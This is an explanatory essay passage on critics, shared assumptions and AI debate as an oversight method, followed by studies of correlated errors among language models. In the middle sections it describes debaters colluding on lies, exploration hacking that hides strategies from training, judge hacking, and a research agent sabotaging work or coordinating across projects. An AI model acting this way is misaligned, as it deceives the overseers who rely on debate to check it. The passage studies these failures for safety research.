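Critics with a very different outlook from the author's seem most likely to make different errors, but they may have trouble arguing with the author at all. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates says that people who disagree about whether it is ever right to return a wrong have no common ground and are bound to despise each other. Popper quotes this passage at the head of his essay *The Myth of the Framework* and sets out to refute the idea behind it, the "myth" that a discussion can't be fruitful unless the participants share a framework of basic assumptions.

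Popper admits that such discussions are difficult and may not end in agreement. He measures their value by how much the participants learn, and people who already agree have little to teach each other. One of his examples is a story from Herodotus in which King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' bodies. He then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead fathers, how much they would take to burn the bodies instead. Both groups were horrified. Nobody argued for anything, but Popper thinks that an encounter like this can lead people to question customs they had taken for laws of nature.

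Popper still requires participants to want to get closer to the truth and to be ready to learn from one another, by criticising the other side's view in its strongest form and listening to the reply. They also need enough logic to work out what a theory implies. He advises them to ask whether a theory's consequences are acceptable, instead of how to prove its premises. This avoids the endless demand for further proof that Sextus described. But if the two sides disagree about whether a consequence is acceptable, one will conclude that the theory has been refuted, while the other will accept the consequence as a discovery.

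Judged debate does not meet Popper's condition that participants be ready to learn, because a debater that gains only by winning has no reason to be. At most, such a debate can have a judge who is ready to learn.

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that some evidence against a theory cannot come to light without a rival theory, so a critic who stays within the accepted one will never find it. His example is Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Nineteenth-century thermodynamics held that heat can never turn entirely into work without some other change. A particle that keeps moving because the surrounding liquid is warm breaks this rule.

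To show this directly, a physicist would have to follow the particle's exact path, calculate the work it does against friction, and detect the matching loss of heat in the liquid. Feyerabend thought this impossible, because any thermometer fluctuates by about as much as the effect it would have to measure. The successful test came from a rival theory, which held that heat is the motion of molecules. Einstein used it in 1905 to predict that a particle's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, so it should be about twice as far away after four minutes as after one. Jean Perrin's measurements confirmed the prediction.

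Feyerabend somewhat overstates how hidden the evidence was. Henri Poincaré said in 1904, before Einstein's paper, that Brownian motion seemed to conflict with the accepted law. But he too was thinking of molecules in motion, so the example still shows how people can use a rival theory to work out what to measure.

Perrin's work is a weaker example of criticism without a common standard, because he and his opponents trusted the same instruments even though their theories differed. His opponents could accept measurements made with a microscope and a clock without believing in molecules. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist who had long doubted that atoms exist, changed his mind partly because of Perrin's work.

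### Fogelin on deep disagreement

Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (first published in 1985), holds that argument depends on extensive agreement. In one example, a man explains his route by saying he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion tells him to get the ice cream last, because it will melt. They can argue like this because they both know the local roads and prefer their ice cream frozen. People who argue also need shared procedures. If two people disagree about which baseball player hit more triples, they can look it up, but if one of them rejected record books in general, they would have nothing to discuss.

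A disagreement is deep, in Fogelin's sense, when it comes from a clash between such background commitments. His main example is racial quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered from discrimination and burden others who never gained by it. Defenders answer that the prejudice was directed at a group, so the group has a claim to redress. Both sides can accept the same history and statistics and reason carefully, but still differ over whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin sees no way to settle this by argument. Bringing the assumptions into the open may not help, since each belongs to a system of beliefs and habits that support one another.

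Other philosophers think he draws too strong a conclusion. Wright distinguishes the modest claim that argument cannot settle some disputes from the radical claim that no rational method can. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that deep disagreements can have a rational resolution, because it may be rational for both sides to suspend judgement. Suspending judgement is sensible when the question is the age of a fossil, but a town that has to allocate school places by September must use some rule in the meantime.

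In *What are Deep Disagreements?*, Arroyo (2024) finds that Fogelin's essay contains two incompatible models, apparently without his noticing. Arroyo's keywords contrast ultimate beliefs with belief systems. The difference matters to a critic because people might examine a single assumption while relying on everything else they accept, whereas a conflict between entire systems leaves them less to rely on. Such conflicts are probably rare. Fogelin says that someone whose beliefs about the second coming we find mad may be an expert on short-term leases.

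He also requires more common ground than some disputes need, since an astrologer and an astronomer can both see whether a prediction for Tuesday comes true. His argument is strongest when the two sides have no such test, as in the school lottery debate.

### Longino's four conditions

*From Popper to Standpoint Theory* argues that Popper and his opponents paid too little attention to reception, meaning how a community must be made up to recognise good ideas and discuss them fruitfully. Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, gives a detailed account of such a community.

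She starts from the gap between data and theories. Archaeologists who find chipped stones may take them as evidence that men hunted or that women gathered and prepared plants, depending on what they already assume about early human societies. The stones alone don't decide between these readings. If everyone in the field makes the same assumption, nobody notices that it is one. Longino concludes that scientists can check such assumptions only by criticising one another, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she sets four conditions for doing this effectively:

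- **Venues.** The community has places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- **Uptake.** Its beliefs change over time in response to the criticism.
- **Public standards.** Critics appeal to standards that everyone can know and use.
- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Anyone's view deserves a hearing at first, but people can lose their equal standing if they refuse to engage with criticism.

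Without public standards, an author could dismiss any objection as a matter of taste. But a standard may itself contain the assumption that needs criticism. Longino therefore lets people challenge one standard while holding others fixed. For example, if a rule that counts every sharp stone as a weapon fails to predict the wear on the stones' edges, archaeologists could reject the rule and question their method for studying wear later. They never have to meet Sextus's demand to justify all their standards at once.

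Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's account makes objectivity a matter of agreement about local standards. The worry is reasonable, since a community could meet all four of her conditions and still agree on something false. The conditions make it more likely that somebody will challenge the mistake, but don't guarantee that the challenge will succeed. According to Rolin (2021), Longino also considers it necessary for the community to include diverse perspectives. This is because people with different background assumptions are better at noticing one another's, as Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains.

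A judged debate between two copies of one model provides a venue for criticism. Uptake is harder to assess, because the judge may change her mind but the debaters have no reason to concede. If the debate is part of training, the verdict changes the model afterwards. That counts as uptake only if the judge decided on the merits of the criticism, since a verdict won by a misleading argument also changes the model.

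A debate's subject determines whether it has public standards. The definition of sorting is public, but the judge of the school lottery debate has only her own idea of fairness, which neither copy can see. A debater that knew her idea could criticise it, but this would be risky because she would also rule on the criticism.

The copies have equal abilities and equal turns to speak, so the condition of equality holds between them. Neither is equal to the judge, because she decides who wins and does not have to answer objections to her verdict, so she can't lose her authority by ignoring them. The equality between the copies is not tempered either, unless the rules penalise a debater for evading questions. The copies also probably share most of their background assumptions, so the arrangement lacks the diversity Longino considers necessary.

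### The positions compared

These philosophers differ over how much critics must have in common with the people they criticise, and over what should set the critics apart.

| Philosopher | What the two sides must share | What kind of independence the critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | A willingness to hear the other side; he sets no further standard | Sincere belief in the opposing case, which usually brings different information; a devil's advocate will do if no believer exists |
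| Goldman | Nothing, but a novice needs some evidence he can assess, such as past predictions | Partly independent errors, so that the critic is less likely to approve a false claim than a true one |
| Popper | A wish to find the truth, a readiness to learn and enough logic to draw out consequences | A different outlook, from which the author can learn |
| Feyerabend | No common theory, though his example relies on measurements both sides accept | A rival theory, which leads the critic to different information |
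| Fogelin | Background beliefs, preferences and procedures for settling disputes | None in particular |
| Longino | Public standards that are themselves open to criticism | Different background assumptions, and equal standing with the author |

Only Fogelin and Longino make a substantial common standard a condition of argument, but the others also need one when somebody has to decide who is right. For Popper, critics can learn from an encounter that settles nothing, whereas a judge in an AI debate has to reach a verdict. A common standard lets the judge recognise when an objection succeeds, even if different assumptions helped the critic find it. Mathematicians who study debate specify that standard in advance, as a check that even a very limited judge can carry out.

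## Mathematical proofs about debate and what they assume

The mathematics of debate belongs to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The judge is a simple program, and the debaters are far more powerful ones. The theorems show that such a judge can settle a surprisingly wide range of problems by following a debate, but they assume a capable opponent that tries to win and a final check that everyone accepts.

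### The 2018 theorem

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether a method is practical. A program that tries every combination of items takes exponential time, because each extra item doubles the work. With 100 items, the fastest computers would need thousands of years.

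Irving and colleagues begin with a polynomial-time judge working alone, which can solve the class of problems called P. If one debater can show the judge some evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. An opponent extends the range further. When Alice and Bob speak once each, the judge learns whether Alice can say something to which Bob has no good reply. With more turns, the condition for Alice to win is

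∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's program, which outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice chooses x₀ and x₂, and Bob chooses x₁ and x₃. The formula means that Alice has a first statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a second statement, and so on until the judge accepts.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which player would win a turn-limited game of Go if both played perfectly. According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal debate, in which each debater always makes the best available move, gives the right answer.

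Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, partly because the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. The theorem also assumes that "we can choose" a judge to fit the problem, which isn't possible when the judge is a person. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

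### Eight numbers

A small example, modelled on Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute with little work. The judge wants to know the sum of 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 8, 2 and 6. She can add two numbers at a time, but can look at only one item on the list. The sum is 40. Alice says it is 42, and Bob disputes this. Alice must then give a separate sum for each half of the list, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

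| Split | Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's sums for the two halves | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 8, 2, 6 | 42 | 21 and 21 | Second half |
| Second | 3, 8, 2, 6 | 21 | 11 and 10 | Second half |
| Third | 2, 6 | 10 | 2 and 8 | Second half |

Alice is now committed to the last number being 8. The judge looks at it, sees a 6 and rules for Bob. Alice could have hidden the extra 2 somewhere else, but she couldn't have got rid of it, because the correct sums of the two halves add up to 40. If she had said 40 and given the true sums, Bob would have lost whichever half he chose at each split. A list of about a million numbers would need only 20 splits.

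The debate relies on a shared standard in two places. Both debaters accept the rules of addition, so the judge can reject any pair of halves that does not add up to Alice's total. They also accept that the judge's reading of the list settles what the last number is. Otherwise, Alice could keep insisting that it is an 8.

Bob needs a reason to look for the wrong half and the ability to recognise it. Suppose both debaters were rewarded whenever the judge accepted Alice's answer. Bob could pick the first half at the first split, where Alice's sum of 21 is correct. Alice could then tell the truth from that point on, and the judge would check one number, find it correctly reported, and accept the wrong total of 42 without making a mistake herself. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the debaters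 could collude on lies that sound consistent.

A shared blind spot has the same effect even if the rewards are opposed. Suppose the last number is badly written, and both debaters misread it as an 8. Both get 42, so Bob has nothing to dispute, and the judge, who would have read the number correctly, never looks at it. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, since debaters with unlimited power overlook nothing. It therefore requires independent incentives but gives no reason for Bob to be a different model rather than a copy of Alice. Real models do overlook things, so Bob's errors have to differ from Alice's at least sometimes.

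### Human judgement as an oracle

For most questions that people want AI systems to answer, a judge can't just look up a number. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent human judgement by an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it but whose inner workings are hidden. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

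The debaters and the judge all consult the same oracle. The judge does this by asking a human rater, and the debaters do it by predicting, from their training, what a rater would say. The right answer to a larger question is whatever someone would get by following a set of instructions and asking the oracle at every step that requires judgement. If raters read the badly written 6 as an 8, the right answer to the sum is 42. The theorems assume such a criterion of truth without the justification Sextus asked for.

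The black box is also why debate needs an opponent. Complexity theorists have long known that a weak judge can check the work of a single powerful program on any problem in PSPACE, as long as the problem is mathematically precise. The methods for doing this use the inner workings of the computation, so they fail in general when part of it is a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge can still check the work in that case if two programs compete.

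Their paper also addresses the 2018 theorem's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the sum example, Bob could find the wrong half by adding it up, but he would never finish if the list had 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. An honest debater might therefore lose for lack of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

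In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning has T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, only slightly more than the reasoning itself takes. The judge asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The honest side wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. A developer training a model to draft contracts could thus show raters only a few sentences from each contract, no matter how long it is.

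People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle's answers vary at random. They imagine a researcher who asks a model to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a three-quarters probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate. This kind of debate about the school lottery could establish what proportion of people consider it fair, but not whether it is fair.

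When steps depend on chance, Alice has a new way to cheat: she could resolve every uncertain step in her own favour, so that each looked plausible but the whole sequence was extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. In the 2023 protocol, each debater obtains a random number from a separate copy of the other, and the two numbers together decide what happens at that step, so neither debater controls the outcome. This is a form of cross-examination using copies that cannot communicate. A developer can create such a copy by removing the earlier messages from a model's context. The copies have the same weights, and the method requires only that they have separate information.

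Under the theorem for varying judgements, the honest side wins with a probability of at least three-fifths, which repeated debates can raise. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, a measure of how far the final answer can shift when raters' opinions shift slightly. For a computation that is very sensitive to such shifts, K may be so large that debate saves no effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check a version of this proof.

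The debaters have to predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too much to assume. Alice also has to write an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. For a large program, this would mean explaining how and why every part of the code works. Some correct answers may have no such explanation.

### Obfuscated arguments

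The eight-number game avoids long explanations because Alice only has to defend the part that Bob challenges, but Bob has to know which part to challenge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the original form of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is very hard to locate, and they had no remedy for this.

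Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but doesn't know which. If only one is false and he picks a claim to challenge at random, he will pick a true one 999 times in 1,000. Alice can then defend it honestly, and the judge will rule in her favour.

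Bob knows that the argument contains an error, but the rules give him no credit unless he can say where. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she gains this advantage without being more capable than Bob. Replacing Bob with a different model would help only if that model could find the factor. Opposed rewards and a shared standard of truth don't help, because Bob is already trying to win and both debaters already accept the same rules of arithmetic.

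### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that Bob can express this kind of doubt. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of the smaller claims and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

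In the prime number example, Bob can give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9 per cent, which fits his belief that just one is false. To win, Alice must find a claim for which this figure is badly wrong, but she can't because she doesn't know where the factor is. Alice therefore loses when neither debater can locate the error, whereas in the original game Bob lost.

The main results are that an honest prover can always win with a suitable argument, and that an honest estimator with a similar amount of computation can win on average against a dishonest prover. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself. A copy of the prover therefore seems independent enough to be the estimator, as long as the two have opposing rewards.

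An argument is suitable only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. The argument from a thousand ranges is very unstable. If each claim has a probability of 100 per cent, the number is prime, but at 99.9 per cent it may well not be. An honest Alice who argued this way would lose even if the number were prime. She would need a more stable argument, and if none existed, the protocol would reject a true claim.

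Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the judge cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. In their example of a programmer defending new code, Alice would supply enough overlapping tests that no single one was crucial. This seems reasonable for evidence that people have to interpret, but it is less attractive for a mathematical proof, where one bad step can invalidate the whole argument.

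The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability. Three other researchers found the error, helped correct it, and joined the three original authors on the 2026 version.

### How much the judge must read

A judge's time may be scarcer than the debaters'. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must read, from the debate and the question combined, to decide the question correctly.

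Suppose the disputed calculation is a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then one more for its output and two for its inputs. These 23 bits are enough to decide the dispute because she knows what each gate is supposed to do. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

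The same idea works when the calculation is the judge's own procedure for deciding a debate. Alice simulates the procedure, and Bob points to a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge needs to read at most a constant multiple of log n bits to decide any question of n bits that debate can efficiently decide. There is also a lower limit on how many bits she must read. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach only about a million different positions, so she cannot decide a question whose answer depends on more than about a million bits.

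These figures assume all-powerful debaters and count only what the judge reads, not the more than a million outputs that Alice still has to write out. In theory, a judge who knows the rules can assess one step out of context, but a person may find this hard and may make more mistakes. Irving and colleagues raised this concern in 2018, when they imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time.

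### Choosing what to check at random

Prover–estimator debate guarantees only that Bob can win on average over many questions, and his best strategy may depend on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that removes both limitations. This protocol also works for stable arguments, and is simpler because Bob does not have to estimate whether any particular claim is true.

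Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 90 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice names 60 papers that she says meet both conditions. If the assumption fails this test, at most 45 papers do, so at least 15 of her 60 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. After ten independent checks, the chance that he has found no false claim is below 6 per cent.

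If Alice had claimed the support of only 46 papers, a single false claim could reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it would be one in 46. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once, even if she is right.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity using fractional block sensitivity (ρ). Bob gives each smaller claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If errors have changed the conclusion and Bob picks a claim at random in proportion to the weights that give this smallest sum, he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example of the 60 papers, each paper has a weight of 1/15, so ρ is 4.

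The debate may continue through several levels, for instance if Alice has to defend her claim about one paper by breaking it down further. With d levels, Bob's chance of exposing a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, his chance is at least one in 64, so he would need perhaps a few hundred attempts to be confident of exposing it. Checking everything would be much harder, since splitting each claim into 90 at all three levels would produce 729,000 final questions.

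An honest Alice always wins if she can answer the smaller questions and find an argument below the limit. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. A substantially better protocol would need some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could read a person's judgement like computer code.

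The critic needs much less independence under this protocol. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but a blind spot he shares with Alice does no harm if it concerns only the smaller claims. If both wrongly believe that a paper is sound, Bob may still pick it, and the judge may then notice the mistake. Bob has to pick fairly, because if he wanted Alice to win, he could choose only papers he knew to be sound. A simple program could make the random choice instead.

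In some cases the judge may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct protocols with a single prover for computations that consult an oracle. Li and colleagues explain that these protocols work if the computation still gives the right answer when a small fraction of the oracle's replies are corrupted, or if the oracle has a special algebraic structure. Human judgement probably lacks such a structure, so the first condition seems more useful. It closely resembles the stability that Li and colleagues require.

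### When the judge is wrong

All these protocols end with a question to the judge. Random mistakes in the judge's answers are manageable because they tend to cancel out over many debates, but systematic mistakes are more serious. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem what debate can achieve if the judge, modeled as an oracle, gives wrong answers to some set of questions.

Even a rare mistake by the judge can decide a debate. Suppose the judge reads a list of a million numbers correctly except for one 6, which she misreads as an 8. Someone checking entries at random would almost never find the mistake. But if Alice knows about it, she can claim a total that is 2 too high and place the whole error in that entry. Bob correctly picks the half containing the error 20 times, which leads the judge to the one number she misreads, and she accepts Alice's claim. This is called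 judge hacking, and a better critic would not prevent it, because Bob already made every choice correctly.

Irving and colleagues suggest asking several randomly chosen judges and taking a majority vote. If three judges each have a 20 per cent chance of error and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Independent errors therefore matter among judges as well as between author and critic. Even with independent errors, a majority vote can be less reliable than a single judge on a question that misleads most people. If each of three judges has a 70 per cent chance of error, the majority will be wrong 78 per cent of the time, and a dishonest debater will try to steer the debate towards such questions.

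They also suggest giving more weight to people who judge well. They mention research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was less prone to belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Another suggestion is to find out which kinds of question people cannot judge reliably, even if nobody can improve their judgement.

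Buhl and colleagues propose letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. In the list of a million numbers, Bob could then keep the dispute from ending at the number the judge misreads. He would have to know the judge's weakness, though, and Alice could use the same power to block a question that would expose her. The rules would have to limit blocking and provide another way to settle the dispute, or the judge would have to leave it undecided.

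### What a developer would have to show

A theorem about ideal debaters does not establish that a particular AI system is safe. Buhl and colleagues set out what else would be needed as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate and would have to defend four claims.

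The first assumption is that training has worked, so that neither debater could do much better by playing differently. A model might prevent this by deliberately avoiding certain strategies, such as strong counterarguments that it wants to hide from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. One of their ideas is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back.

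Developers would also have to show that debaters who play well give mostly correct answers. For this, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an impossibly long procedure in which people judge every argument and counterargument. The debate has to reach nearly the same answers as that procedure, and the procedure has to be reliable. The procedure may be unreliable if a debater uses a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, since a judge who sees only the last step won't notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover–estimator debate does not. Some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may also be impossible to put into arguments.

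The third claim is that the agent's error rate stays low after deployment. Buhl and colleagues would continue the debates and the training during deployment, because the agent may face unfamiliar questions or behave differently when it believes training is over.

Finally, developers would have to show that the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They place the agent in a data centre with no outside connection, reset the data centre after each project, and release a research paper only if it passes several debates. Successful sabotage would then require more errors than the agent is likely to make.

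The last claim depends on the errors staying separate. Buhl and colleagues warn that agents in different projects might coordinate without communicating, because they are versions of the same system. Repeated debates have a similar weakness, since a paper that exploits a mistake common to all the judges could pass every debate. The argument also assumes a setting that can tolerate some errors, so it does not cover systems where a single bad action could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the case is not strong with current techniques.

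Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate transcript conveys.

Apart from those about protocols with randomly chosen checks, the theorems mostly assume that an honest critic can recognise an error. Researchers have to measure how often a language model recognises errors made by another model or by a copy of itself.

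## How often AI models make the same mistakes, and whether a different model makes a better critic

Suppose an AI model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A critic that missed a quarter of the errors in earlier tests on other models' work then checks every answer. If its misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes, it will miss 5 of the 20 errors. But suppose 12 of the 20 come from a false belief that the critic shares, such as an outdated dose limit for a drug. The critic will accept all 12 and miss a quarter of the other 8, so it will miss 14 errors in total.

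A critic that is a copy of the author would share most of its false beliefs. Whether a different model would share fewer depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same question about human programmers. In N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, several people each write a program to the same specification without consulting one another, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions will both fail on one input in a million.

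John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than unrelated failures would explain. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

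A later analysis of the faults found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. A critic trained differently from the model it checks might not share that model's false belief, but both may still find the same questions hard.

### Counting effective votes

Error correlation is usually calculated as

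r = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates. It is 0 if they err together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For the author and critic described earlier, who each get 10 questions in 100 wrong and share eight of those errors, r is 0.78.

Correlated errors make a panel of judges less informative than it looks. When n judges err independently and equally often, the variance of their average error is 1/n of a single judge's. With a mean correlation of r between pairs, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

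effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation r is 0, every judge counts in full, and when it is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge. Adding judges brings the effective number of judges closer to 1/r but never above it, so at a correlation of 0.25, a thousand judges count as fewer than four independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

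All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label. A majority vote of the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel with independent errors. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

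For judging a critic, it is more useful to know how often a second model errs on items that the first got wrong. If both models have error rate e and their errors have correlation r, this rate is e + r(1 − e). Kohli's models were wrong on about 32 per cent of items on average, so a second model would be wrong on roughly 59 per cent of the items that the first got wrong.

Shared difficulty, the second cause in the Knight and Leveson experiment, seems to explain little of this. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each model's errors within the groups. The shuffling kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other connection between the models, and the mean correlation fell to 0.06. However, some items may be hard for models but not for people.

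Another possible explanation is that the models share a broader idea of contradiction than most people, including the annotators. Given the sentences "A woman is carrying an umbrella" and "The sun is shining," a strict reader will say that the first neither implies nor contradicts the second, while a looser one may see a contradiction. On the items that all nine models failed, about half of the errors came from wrongly choosing "contradiction." But the correlation was also high, at 0.44, when the same models chose the better of two responses in a test with more definite right answers.

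### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so agreement alone is a poor sign of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong option.

One of their collections, HELM, contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a larger collection from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of these models both erred, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13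 per cent expected by chance.

Some of this agreement may not come from shared false beliefs. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others to any reader. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of the models contributed to a pair's agreement on errors. In the Hugging Face collection, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. In HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was 13.5 points higher.

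Models from different companies can also make nearly the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Someone who chose one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

### More capable models, more similar errors

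Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong, which are the ones where a critic could help. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

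Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, with a third of those joint errors matching, so chance agreement is about 81.3 per cent. If both models are right on 84 questions and give the same wrong answer to 4, they agree on 88, and CAPA is about 0.36. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two nearly undecided models are not treated as completely disagreeing just because they slightly favour different options.

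Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They call this concerning because people are likely to rely more on AI oversight as errors become harder for humans to find.

More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes worth about 1.4 independent ones. Each model made only about 30 errors, so a few mistakes in the reference answers could have raised the correlation considerably.

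Accurate models may share errors because they now miss only the hardest questions. Hossain and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how hard each item was for five smaller models with publicly available weights. On these 400 pairs, the adjustment hardly changed the correlation between leading models. But the leading models may find different questions hard than the smaller ones do, so this result does not rule out the explanation.

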